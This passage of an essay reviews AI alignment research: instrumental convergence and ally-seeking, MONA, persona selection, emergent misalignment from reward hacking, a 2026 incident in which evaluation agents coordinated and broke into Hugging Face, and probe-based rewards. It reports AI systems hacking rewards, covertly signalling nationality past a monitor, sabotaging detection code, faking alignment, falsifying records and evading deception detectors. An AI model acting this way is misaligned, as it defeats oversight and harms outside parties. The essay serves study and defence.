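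Thorstad also questions whether swapping rewards reveals anything about real agents. Suppose he values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but he was never equally likely to acquire those values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime either. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, so some reward functions in an orbit are more likely than others.

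The strongest reply is Krakovna and Kramar's version, which keeps what training has fixed and shuffles only the rewards of unvisited states. Thorstad doubts that capable language models would generalise so badly to new situations. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. That answer shows that the model could identify the right choice in a conversation, but it is weak evidence about what a model would do after long training that rewarded the wrong choice more.

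Other recent work makes more specific objections. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, which weakens one reason for wanting an ally to protect them. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats convergence as happening only under certain conditions and looks for it in checkpoints of OLMo-3, a language model. A second model scores the checkpoints' written responses to six kinds of task for convergent behaviour. The test can detect reasoning about power, but a written response isn't itself an attempt to gain power.

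### Applying the theorems to an outside ally

An ally with money and computing power would probably let an agent reach outcomes it couldn't reach alone, so the theorems' central idea still applies. But the swapping argument also requires that declining the alliance put those outcomes out of reach. If the agent can seek an ally later, it loses very little by declining now. A failed attempt could lead to shutdown, which would eliminate almost all of its options, so an agent that wants to keep its options open may prefer to wait for a safer opportunity.

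The 75% figure also assumes that the agent can direct the ally to the best of the three outcomes. If the ally chooses for its own reasons, as a copy that wants its own reward might, the agent is comparing one random outcome with another and prefers the ally's only half the time.

The theorems also leave out what the agent must give up to gain the ally. With rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1, subtract a fixed cost k from each of the ally's three outcomes. The probability that gaining the ally is still the better choice is

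3/4 − k + k⁴/4

A penalty of 0.1 reduces the probability from 75% to 65%, and a penalty of 0.25 reduces it to about 50%. These percentages are shares of hypothetical reward functions. Treating them as the chance that a real agent would seek an ally would require evidence that training produces goals in similar proportions.

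## Whether training would produce an ally-seeking policy

Training might never produce an agent that looks for an outside ally, even if having one would raise the score in every run, as Byrnes concedes in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*. Training could produce such an agent if it stumbled on the strategy and earned reward for it, or if it worked out the strategy in advance and succeeded at the first attempt.

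### Stumbling on the strategy or planning it

An agent can discover the strategy by chance only if it leaves the sandbox (the sealed-off computer in which developers run it), sets up a copy or recruits a helper, and receives help that improves its score before scoring ends. If this takes five independent steps, and the agent takes each with a probability of 1%, it would complete the scheme in one episode out of ten billion on average. At 1,000 episodes per update, the first success would come after about ten million updates.

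The full scheme becomes much more likely if its early steps earn reward by themselves. Internet access lets an agent look up answers, and a note left where other agents can read it may bring back a useful file. Reward can then make each of these steps common, even without the rest of the scheme. If all five steps reached a probability of 50%, the full scheme would occur in one episode out of 32. Steps that earn nothing by themselves, such as saving money for later, would stay rare.

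Byrnes expects brain-like systems to plan, and an agent that plans doesn't need these rehearsals. He doesn't expect reinforcement learning on human feedback to produce such planning. In his view, it makes a language model more polite and more relevant but slightly less capable.

Byrnes is less sure about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the result, as the tests do for the coding agent. Models trained this way have lied and cheated. He calls it "not obviously an outlandish idea" that a vastly scaled-up version could produce language models that want to copy themselves to outside computers and launch coups.

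His contrast between planning and stumbling is also less clear for language models. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has been trained on text about spies, mutinies and computer worms. It could propose an alliance the first time one would help, without having learned from rewards what alliances are for. Reinforcement learning would only have to make it more likely to act on what it had learned from that text.

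Developers could try to prevent such plans by keeping an agent too ignorant of its situation, or too incompetent, to make them. Byrnes accepts that this works in principle, but he doubts that such a limited agent could do the work people would most want from it, such as helping to protect the world from later AI systems that lack those limits.

### The period that reward covers

A scheme receives no reward for benefits that arrive after scoring has ended. Shah raised this objection to Byrnes, and it can count strongly against ally-seeking. Suppose an ally needs a month to become useful, an episode lasts an hour, and looking for an ally lowers the reward for that hour by 0.02. The reward used in training then reflects the loss but not the later benefit. Under the exponential update with step size 1, the odds of the ally-seeking strategy fall to a hundredth of their starting value in about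 230 steps.

However, this pressure acts only on attempts to gain an ally. An agent that would like an ally but sees no opportunity does its work as usual and loses no reward, so this pressure does not remove the desire. Selection can also act over a period longer than a training episode. If a company tries out several versions of an agent for a month and keeps the one that made the most money, it selects for effects over that month, even if each episode lasted only an hour.

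Byrnes gives his young son's 30-year career plan as a counterexample, which shows that a learner can care about the distant future. It is weaker evidence about what an agent trained on short tasks would care about, because children get career plans from parents, friends and stories, and enjoy immediate approval for having them. An agent would need a comparable source of distant goals.

Byrnes suggests that such goals could arise by accident. He writes in a footnote that a set-up that seems to produce only short-term desires may also produce long-term ones. He describes this as an argument that things might go wrong, not that they definitely will, which is close to Shah's more cautious view.

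### Rewarding one step at a time

If long scoring periods make long schemes profitable, developers can deliberately shorten the period. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, develop this idea at Google DeepMind, with Shah as senior author. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a that maximises the immediate reward plus everything expected later:

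r(s, a) + E[later rewards]

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will turn out to be:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval. The overseer considers an action's later consequences, but training gives the agent no credit for anything that happens after the action. The overseer must therefore base its approval on a prediction of how the action will turn out, without observing the result.

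MONA targets *multi-step* reward hacks, which need at least two steps, none of which would have earned the reward alone. Gaining an ally is a hack of this kind. Suppose the coding agent sends a copy of itself to an outside server, and the copy later helps it pass its tests. In ordinary training, sending the copy gets credit for the later success. Under MONA, its only reward is the overseer's approval. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the plan, because an action with no visible use gets no approval.

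Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this claim. In their model, an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The incentive to control approval is a weakness, because the agent could still gain by persuading the overseer that a harmful action is useful, for instance by presenting the copy as a backup.

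### Three experiments with MONA

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model had to turn a programming problem into ten tests and then write code that passed them. A second model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better. Both agents tried writing trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this behaviour.

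In another experiment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow pointed to the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality did so every time.

The ordinary agent learned to covertly signal the applicant's nationality through its tone. It described a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio" if she was Welsh, but an "extremely low margin" that needed careful thought if she was English. The monitor almost never flagged this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, which confirmed that it was using this information. The MONA agent's performance hardly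 changed, and it scored about as well as an agent could without knowing the nationality.

An accident suggests that the monitor's penalty did not teach the model to conceal nationality. In one run, the researchers reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, so the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still left nationality out and encoded it in its tone. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training, and that this tendency shaped which strategies it tried.

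The third experiment used a small grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each block it pushed into the hole, and the episode was supposed to end when the camera detected the first block going in. Agents trained to look many steps ahead blocked the camera with one block and then got both blocks into the hole. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent did what the designers wanted. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well at some horizons without blocking the camera.

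These tests are small, and the two with language models had only two steps per episode. The researchers had also told the programming model to write bad code at first so that training had something to improve. The tests still show how easily multi-step hacks arise under ordinary training. In the loan task, the ordinary agent first found a hack that needed little coordination between its two steps, and later replaced it with a better one that needed both steps.

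### What MONA would cost

MONA loses its protection if approval depends on results. In another version of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the outcome as approval for the rewritten application. The model learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the copy through the application's tone, and the hack returned. Asking better forecasters carries a similar risk. If the overseer consulted a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that the strategy was cheating.

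Relying on the overseer's foresight also limits what the agent can learn. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that strong players thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA, because nobody could have approved it in advance. They don't recommend the method for current systems, where developers can still mostly find and correct the hacks.

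Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he thinks it would make an agent too weak. Farquhar and colleagues partly answer this by noting that people can judge plans they couldn't have devised, so a MONA agent could still outperform its overseer. How much ability it would lose depends on how much valuable work requires steps that look useless beforehand. A surprising move in Go is safe to reward because the rules define winning exactly. In business or research, the reward is only a proxy, so a surprising success may be a discovery or an exploit. An overseer who doesn't understand it can't tell which, and MONA gives up both.

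Developers could also have training look M steps ahead and use approval to cover the rest. In the grid experiment, a larger M tended to improve performance but also made the hack more likely. Byrnes thinks the training of current language models already resembles MONA in some ways, and that this has limited the damage so far. He worries that developers will give up these features to get more capable systems.

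MONA removes only one reason for training to produce long schemes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model may still pursue them because of a character it acquired in some other way. Language models acquire their character largely by imitating people.

### Abilities learned by imitation

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Byrnes argues that the source of an AI's abilities determines how dangerous it will be. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than people. An AI that could found companies or invent new sciences would be taking actions that random choice would almost never produce, so something must explain how it finds them. Byrnes sees only two explanations that work in practice.

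One explanation is *consequentialism*, in which the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms work this way, and Byrnes thinks they turn mild goals into ruthless ones. For example, "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a drive to maximise the probability that the human is happy, which could justify drugging the human by force. The other explanation is *imitation*. A language model learns to predict what people write and then writes it, so by default it behaves roughly as people do.

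Byrnes thinks today's language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, and he doesn't expect them to be ruthless. But he thinks imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know. In his view, either language models will stay within that limit and another kind of AI will overtake them, or developers will push them past it. He argues that in both cases the new ability will have to come from consequentialism.

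Byrnes defends the limit with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in a similar position built all of science and industry without outside instruction. To do the same, the models would have to keep updating their own networks with new ideas, and they would need a way to choose which ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would accumulate. Byrnes thinks the choice must depend on which ideas work, and that centuries of such selection would gradually reduce the influence of human text to almost nothing.

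Commenters objected to several steps. One argued that people are consequentialists without being ruthless, so a sufficiently good imitation of people should be able to invent things without being ruthless either. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but it can't imitate the learning process well enough to apply it to a subject nobody has invented yet.

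Another commenter thought developers could keep training the model's character as it learned, so that training would always select partly for good character. The model could also check each update against its existing values, much as people interpret new experiences in light of the values they already hold. The commenter thought this approach would more likely than not produce "nice AIs", but was less confident about superintelligence. They also doubted that imitation and consequentialism are the only possibilities, since people also learn a great deal from observations that merely surprise them.

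The box thought experiment shows that open-ended learning needs some test of success, but not that every such test produces ruthlessness. A program that checks proofs can select good mathematics for centuries without rewarding anyone for gaining control of the box. Byrnes would answer that more computing power would still help to find proofs. That answer repeats the ally argument and relies on the same premises about what the agent wants and how far ahead it plans, so the thought experiment doesn't independently support that argument.

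### The persona selection model

The same month, three Anthropic researchers gave a more detailed account of what imitation produces. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and fictional AIs, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict how a system will generalise from a training example, the researchers ask what sort of character would have given the answer in that example.

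This would explain some odd results. A model trained to write insecure code may start to express a wish to harm people, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. After training on archaic bird names, a model may state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century. In each case, the training example is evidence about the speaker's character or situation, and the model adjusts the rest of the Assistant to match. Work on GPT-4o's internal activations supports this reading, since a feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

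If the persona selection model is right, an AI may seek an outside ally because the character it plays would, even if having an ally never raised its reward in training. Playing a helpful professional could make this less likely, since such people rarely build secret power bases. But human writing also contains many conspirators, and many stories about AI feature machines that escape. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about a secret goal, it continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example in stories of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training rewarded this goal, and conclude that it came from those stories.

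A model can therefore learn from imitation the idea of escaping as well as the restraint that prevents it. Developers can influence which of these it learns. Tice and colleagues (2026), cited by Marks and colleagues, found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pretraining text led to better behaviour after later training, while adding descriptions of malign AI led to worse behaviour.

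Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a system's behaviour the Assistant explains. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, an alien agent is only playing the part and could drop it. An intermediate possibility is a simple mechanism that switches between personas to achieve something none of them wants, such as keeping users engaged. They expect that very large amounts of later training would make agency outside any persona more likely. Their impression is that the persona-based model did not become worse at predicting behaviour in 2025, although such training grew substantially that year.

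### How much reinforcement learning adds

Byrnes's division between imitation and consequentialism depends on how much a language model gains from each. To support his claim that pretraining dominates, he cites, among other work, a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues. They compared models before and after RLVR and found that the models with RLVR solved more problems when allowed a single attempt. When both versions had many attempts, the models without RLVR solved at least as many. RLVR seemed to make good answers more frequent without creating new ones.

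Marks and colleagues describe evidence for and against the view that training after pretraining mostly draws out abilities a model already has. Language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text, which suggests the view is right. But small models trained on difficult chess puzzles appeared to gain new abilities, and networks that start from random weights can reach superhuman level at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone. A commenter on Byrnes's essay added that the share of reinforcement learning in training keeps growing, so older results may soon stop applying.

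This dispute matters less for ally-seeking than it seems to, because a language model that has read about conspiracies doesn't need to learn how to conspire. Even if reinforcement learning only makes existing behaviour more common, it could turn ally-seeking from a strategy the model almost never uses into one it uses regularly.

### From small cheats to wider misconduct

Small cheats are common enough in training for reward to reinforce them. If they make a model more willing to deceive or sabotage in general, training could produce an agent that is open to an alliance even if it never rewarded alliances. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) tested an early version of this idea by training a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from flattery to altering a checklist. The researchers then gave the model access to the code that computed its reward,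 which it had never seen in training. It rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 trials and tried to hide the change in seven of those 45. A model without this training never rewrote the code in 100,000 trials. The effect was real but tiny, and the researchers had designed the tasks to lead from one kind of cheating to the next.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a much stronger effect under more realistic conditions. Its researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, its scores for other kinds of misconduct also rose, although nobody had trained it to do those things.

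When the researchers asked the model about its goals, about half of its answers involved reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. It also cooperated with malicious actors in test scenarios, the result closest to accepting an outside ally.

Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but the misconduct continued when it acted as an agent. Preventing the cheating solved the problem. More varied safety training helped, and so did *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75–90%.

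The persona selection model accounts for this result. A model that cheats against its instructions is probably playing a dishonest character, but one that has permission to cheat is only doing as it was told. Marks and colleagues compare the permitted case to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

The experiment supports Byrnes's expectation that small, rewarded violations can grow into a general willingness to do harm, but it counts against his explanation. If successful cheating taught a model to like getting away with things, a sentence permitting the cheating shouldn't make so much difference, since the model performs the same actions and earns the same reward. Byrnes could reply that cheating with permission isn't getting away with anything. But then the effect of a reward depends on how the agent understands what it did, and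 developers have some influence over that.

The study doesn't settle whether cheating makes models seek power on their own initiative. The researchers gave the models knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks that allowed it, and the misconduct appeared mostly in scenarios that offered an opportunity for it. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents found an unintended opportunity.

### The Hugging Face incident

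On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began cybersecurity evaluations with tens of thousands of agents. Each agent worked alone in a sandbox on a task from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents break into software and retrieve a string of text, called a flag, as proof. Over the next five days, many of the agents found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

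OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task but joined anyway.

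Most of the trouble began with tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, but they believed that the scorer would also read their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they set out to fool it. METR judges that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

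The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't make the second check, so the flags they already had would have passed, and the attack didn't improve their score. They were still trying to score well, and the attack shows that a mistaken belief about the grader can lead an agent to do things far from what the grader rewards. The agents also looked for ways to falsify their records. METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

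### Cooperation between the agents

Hundreds of these agents cooperated for days, although agents that each want their own reward have little reason to help one another. They cooperated partly because they all needed a way to fool the scorer. A general method would help every agent that had it, and the agent that found it would lose nothing by sharing it. One agent came to organise much of the work and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others specialised and traded help.

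Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task so that the group could learn from the result. METR reports that agents sometimes did this when they believed they had already seen their flag in a forbidden way and that the scorer would disqualify them. These agents had little to lose. An agent with an impossible task is in the same position, because it expects a reward of 0 without help and could gain up to 1 with it. The earlier calculation most favours looking for allies in such cases.

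Self-interest may not fully explain this behaviour. OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and gathered access and information for what they called "the swarm". They also adopted goals from each other's messages without much suspicion. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An agent that adopts other agents' goals this readily can end up in a conspiracy it would never have planned.

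### Whether training taught the agents to cooperate

The agents in this incident allied with other agents in the same evaluation, whereas the outside allies Byrnes describes are escaped copies that have gathered money and computing power to help an original in the laboratory. The cooperation also raised no agent's score, so it isn't an example of reward reinforcing a successful alliance.

Training may still have contributed. The main model in the attack was an internal research model, and OpenAI found similar behaviour during the reinforcement learning that produced it. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Unauthorised communication became more common during one such run. OpenAI believes it began when agents generalised from other training in which they were allowed to work together. If so, the agents learned to cooperate because developers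 had rewarded cooperation on legitimate tasks, and they then cooperated where it was forbidden.

The evidence on cheating is more direct. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files, inspect system settings and probe the limits of tools became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training reinforced them. In one case, an agent asked to recreate a software package broke through its testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward. The early steps of the Hugging Face attack were the same kind of behaviour, which training had rewarded long before the attack.

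Reward may have caused the rise in communication, but agents could also have become better at noticing each other's notes. METR's investigation didn't cover the incidents in training. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigators to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced such misbehaviour. Investigators could compare the rewards agents received in training when they made contact with those they received when they worked alone on the same tasks. If contact brought higher rewards, training would have been teaching the agents to look for allies, though only inside OpenAI's own systems.

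## Rewards that also depend on the agent's internal state

A behaviourist reward can't favour an honest agent over a liar nobody catches. Suppose two coding agents each submit a repair with a written report. The honest agent admits that it skipped a case and receives 0.8. The liar claims to have checked the case, the grader doesn't notice, and it receives 1.0. Now suppose the developers connect a detector to the agent's activations. It produces a score d between 0 and 1 for intent to deceive, and the developers subtract a multiple of that score:

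R(s, a, h) = R(s, a) − λ d(h)

If the detector gives the honest agent 0.1 and the liar 0.9, the honest agent gets more reward when 0.8λ exceeds 0.2, or when λ is above 0.25. With λ = 0.5, the honest agent gets 0.75 and the liar 0.55, although the grader's score still doesn't reflect the lie. The extra term could also give different rewards to two agents that submit identical reports, if one believes what it wrote and the other is bluffing and happens to be right.

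All this depends on d measuring the right thing.

### Curiosity, sympathy and approval

A curiosity reward depends on the agent's internal state but has nothing to do with its honesty. One simple version is

r = −log P(o)

where P(o) is the probability the agent gave to what it then observed. An event the agent thought 50% likely earns 0.7, and the same event earns 4.6 if the agent thought it 1% likely. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025), Byrnes writes that a curiosity drive makes misalignment worse. One likely reason is that it gives the agent something else to want, namely new experiences, and more computing power and freedom would supply more of them. He concludes that if developers use reinforcement learning at all, rewards that depend on thoughts are necessary for a safe system, but not sufficient.

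The examples that give him hope are two innate human drives, which he describes in *Reward Function Design*. *Sympathy reward* makes a friend's happiness pleasant and a friend's suffering unpleasant, even when the friend is far away and the person only believes that the friend is suffering. *Approval reward* makes it pleasant to impress people one admires. Thought alone can also trigger it, as when someone realises that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment.

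Byrnes thinks people give themselves small doses of approval reward perhaps 10,000 times a day by imagining how they look to others, and that this is part of what we call pride. A person whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little proud while wearing them, even when no friend is present. This kind of pride rewards what the person is doing and thinking at that moment, so it doesn't directly lead to long-range scheming. But approval reward also creates ordinary goals, such as impressing a friend tomorrow, and those can motivate deception.

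### Generalisation upstream of the reward

It is hard to see how an innate reward function could respond to a belief about an absent friend if it has to be fixed in advance. Byrnes explains his answer using the example of a spider. Evolution could build a circuit that detects a large spider in view and produces a negative reward. It could not build one that directly detects a spider that is nearby but out of sight, because that situation resembles the first only in meaning, and nothing in the person's vision indicates it.

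Suppose first that the resemblance affects only what the person learns from rewards, which Byrnes calls generalisation *downstream* of the reward. The hidden spider starts with a value of −1 because it resembles the visible one. But each encounter with a hidden spider brings a reward of 0, so the person learns that closing their eyes solves the problem. Under temporal-difference learning with a step size of 0.1, the hidden spider's value rises to about −0.1 after 22 encounters.

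When generalisation happens *upstream* of the reward, a learned predictor feeds into the reward function itself. For example, a predictor that has learned to recognise signs of spiders triggers a real negative reward of, say, −0.8 when the person merely thinks one is near. The value then settles at −0.8, because the same reward follows every time.

The predictor would unlearn the hidden spider in the same way unless something protected it. For sympathy, Byrnes proposes that innate circuits respond to faces, voices and human touch, and that a predictor learns from those circuits while another person is physically present. At other times its learning rate is zero, but it still responds to thoughts about people. People would therefore learn compassion around others and keep it when alone. All of this is his hypothesis, not an established result in neuroscience, and one commenter doubted that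 the brain has such a system for something as complicated as caring about others' mental states.

To test the idea, Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers to give his spouse a small bubble tea if he lets it destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens. The aliens are too distant ever to affect him, and nobody would ever know. He would refuse because thinking about their suffering is immediately unpleasant to him. An agent with a behaviourist reward has no equivalent displeasure to stop it from accepting.

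The same mechanism can preserve mistakes. Someone who reacts with fear to the mere idea of spiders may encounter thousands of harmless garden spiders and stay afraid, because the reaction itself makes each encounter unpleasant.

Sympathy may also be less reliable than the aliens example implies. Another commenter pointed out that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, despite seeing slaves suffer every day, and argued that much of morality comes from culture and deliberate reasoning. Byrnes can accept much of this, since he offers human kindness only as proof that suitable reward functions exist. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* lists further ways that copying these drives could fail. An AI might care about the wrong beings. Honesty and helpfulness might depend on a balance of power that wouldn't exist between people and a superintelligence.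 In the long run, the AI's desires about future outcomes might overwhelm its desire to behave well.

### Shaping desires too little or too much

Pausing the predictor's learning is one case of a more general strategy. Byrnes describes a brain-like system as having two learning algorithms. One learns facts. Finding out that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, for instance, changes a person's beliefs but not their desires. The other uses rewards to update the value function, which changes what the agent wants. The longer this second algorithm runs, the more closely the agent's desires match the reward function, including its flaws. Byrnes calls this *over-sculpting*. If the reward includes human feedback, for example, the agent may come to favour kidnapping people's families to force those people to give good feedback.

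An obvious remedy is to turn off the second algorithm after a while and leave the first one running. Machine-learning engineers already use a similar method, early stopping, to limit overfitting, which happens when a model starts to learn the noise in its data. Early stopping works because the true pattern is usually simpler than the noise, so the model learns the pattern first.

Byrnes doubts that the desires developers want an agent to have are simpler than the ones they don't. Both "don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" require the agent to model what another person believes. He expects the agent to learn the second first, because it is directly connected to the other person getting annoyed, which the agent can observe. Stopping training early would then preserve a bad desire. Other standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large parameters, wouldn't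 help either, because they also rely on the intended goal being the simple one.

He finds selective limits more promising. He thinks human sympathy pauses only certain updates in certain situations. Developers might also find the agent's concept of "human flourishing", edit its value function to make that concept strongly desirable, and prevent any other desire from becoming as strong. An agent might also limit its own updates. Byrnes imagines a campaigner halfway through a nuclear disarmament project who refuses a drug that would make him content with the world as it is. Such resistance is good for developers only if they like the desires the agent is protecting.

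Too little shaping, or *under-sculpting*, also causes problems. A minor one is that the result depends on which desires the agent happened to acquire first, so developers can't predict it by studying the reward function. The major one is what Byrnes calls *concept extrapolation*. People judge whether some strange future would count as human flourishing by consulting their own feelings about it, so the concept seems to them to extend easily to new cases. An AI without those feelings would have only a bundle of associations, which might conflict in an unfamiliar situation.

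A commenter replied that models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral situations. Byrnes had already argued in a footnote that such situations aren't really new to a language model, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He expects failures of extrapolation to be severe, but admits that this is an impression "without much of a crisp argument underneath it", and he doesn't suggest how to avoid the trade-off.

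### Model features as training rewards

Researchers have begun to train language models with rewards computed from activations. They typically use a *probe*, a small classifier that uses a network's activations to estimate whether some property is present.

The method of Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, is close to the formula at the start of this section. They subtract from the reward a score for an unwanted concept, such as a probe's output. With a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy becomes

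pᵢ ∝ p₀ᵢ exp((rᵢ − λdᵢ) / β)

In the coding example, suppose lying starts at odds of 1 to 99 and β is 0.1. Without the detector, training raises those odds to about 7 to 93. With λ = 0.25, the penalty exactly cancels the extra reward for lying, and the odds stay at 1 to 99. With λ = 0.5, they fall to about 1 to 730. Bhalla and colleagues show that inoculation prompting works in a similar way, because the prompt accounts for the unwanted trait and training then does less to make it a general habit.

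To test this, they planted five traits in the training data of Llama-3.1-8B, including overconfidence and avoidance of conflict. For each trait, they rewrote 5% of the example answers to show it and made the preferred answer show it in 5% of the comparisons, which was enough to teach it to the model. Subtracting the concept score, inoculation prompting, and shifting the model's activations directly during training all substantially reduced the traits. Deleting the words that showed a trait from the data was less reliable for diffuse traits. The researchers knew which traits to look for because they had planted them, but a developer worried about scheming would first have to find a feature that represents it.

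*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT. One pair of probes located factual claims in the model's long answers and estimated which were false. The model then had to maintain, retract or correct each suspect claim, and a second pair of probes scored its retractions and corrections. The reward was that score multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance. A stronger model with web search supplied the labels used to train the probes.

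The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Most of the gain came from the machinery around the model, which picked the best of 32 attempts at each correction:

| Source of the reduction | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Inserting corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it | 35 points |
| Corrections that fixed or withdrew a claim | 13 points |
| The trained model making fewer false claims unaided | 10 points |

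The last row is the best measure of what the model learned from the reward. The model made about 63 claims per answer both before and after training, so it hadn't simply become more cautious. The stronger model whose labels were used in training also judged the results, so any systematic errors in its labels could have affected both training and evaluation. Computing the rewards with probes for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having the stronger model check every correction.

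In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and trained a lie detector on the activations that 5% of them produced in a language model. Simulated graders, who preferred lies they didn't notice, then labelled the rest with the detector's help. Cundy and Gleave found that training on these labels could produce honest models. They recommend detectors that catch over 90% of lies, a strong penalty for drifting from an honest starting model, and training methods that don't let the model explore its own answers. Their models were already fairly honest at the start, which probably made the drift penalty more useful.

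Other researchers have tried using a model's own signals as a reward when no outside reward is available. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two such methods, one of which uses a score the model assigns itself at the last word of its answer.

Prasad and colleagues' probes and Cundy and Gleave's detector don't use the internal state of the agent being trained. Prasad and colleagues compute their rewards from a frozen copy of the starting model as it processes the agent's text. Cundy and Gleave score answers written in advance. A frozen network always produces the same activations for the same text, so two agents that write the same words for different reasons get the same reward. These rewards are therefore still behaviourist by the strict definition, but they can work better than asking a model to grade the text. When Prasad and colleagues used Gemma to choose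 the best of 256 corrections, probes on its activations did nearly 15 percentage points better than asking it for a grade.

### Satisfying the detector

Freezing the copy also protects the probe, because training can't change the activations the probe uses. A reward computed from the agent's own activations could distinguish motives, but training could then change those activations.

The main objection to internal-state rewards is that they can train agents to evade the detector. Suppose a third coding agent lies as well as the first liar, but the detector gives it a score of only 0.1. With λ = 0.5 it earns 0.95, more than either of the other two. Training then favours the liar the detector misses over the obvious one, much as penalties for getting caught do. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz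 calls such training "the Most Forbidden Technique", because developers would lose the tool they need to find out what a model is doing. Experiments reported by Cundy and Gleave and in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) support the concern. Some models trained against deception detectors learned to evade them, though others stayed honest.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends studying the technique anyway. According to the essay, opponents probably fear that leading companies would adopt it and break their own safety checks. It adds that, fortunately, companies would find it very troublesome to rebuild their highly optimised training systems.

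Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz are right about language models. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026), he calls the straightforward version of this training "almost definitely a very bad idea" unless detectors become good enough to catch every harmful thought, which he considers unlikely.

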